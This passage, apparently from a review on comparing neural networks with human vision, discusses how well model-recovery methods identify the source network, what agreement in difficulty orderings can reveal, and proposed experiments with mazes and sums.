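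With 100,000 choices, the method identified the network that produced the data less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it still did so less than 80% of the time. The errors were not random, because the method often picked the same network for data that others had produced. In a larger set of 30 networks, it identified whether the data came from a convolutional network or a vision transformer only 70.3% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time.

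The adjustment makes the networks more alike and therefore harder to tell apart, but without it they predicted people's choices much less well. Linear prediction of brain activity may have a similar problem, since very different networks get similar scores on it, as Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) also found.

These simulations were also easier than a real experiment because the true source of the data was always among the candidates, whereas a human brain is never one of the 20 networks. Avitan and Golan studied only one task, so the 80% figure won't apply everywhere. They recommend testing models on pictures unlike those used for fitting, and on pictures chosen because the models disagree about them.

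### What agreement can reveal

Agreement in difficulty orderings has at least three possible causes: the demands of the tasks, shared training data, and shared design. To separate them, researchers could build systems with and without brain-like features, train each kind with and without human data, and compare all four with people. If only one cause were at work, the agreement with people would be:

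| Cause | Brain-inspired, human data | Brain-inspired, no human data | Non-brain, human data | Non-brain, no human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task demands | High | High | High | High |
| Shared data | High | Low | High | Low |
| Shared design | High | High | Low | Low |

Maniquet and colleagues' results cover only the two columns with human data, because all 15 of their networks learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled. Agreement was high with and without recurrent connections, which counts against recurrence as the cause. Task demands seem a likely explanation, since any viewer gets less information when 80% of an object is covered than when 40% is. But the networks' shared training photographs could also have contributed, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

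Researchers can train networks on mazes and sums without human data, because a program can generate as many of both as a network needs and mark the answers. Most language tasks don't allow this, because people wrote nearly all the text there is. Researchers could train brain-inspired and other networks on equal numbers of mazes and sums, in the same format, and see which networks do worse on long sums than on large mazes.
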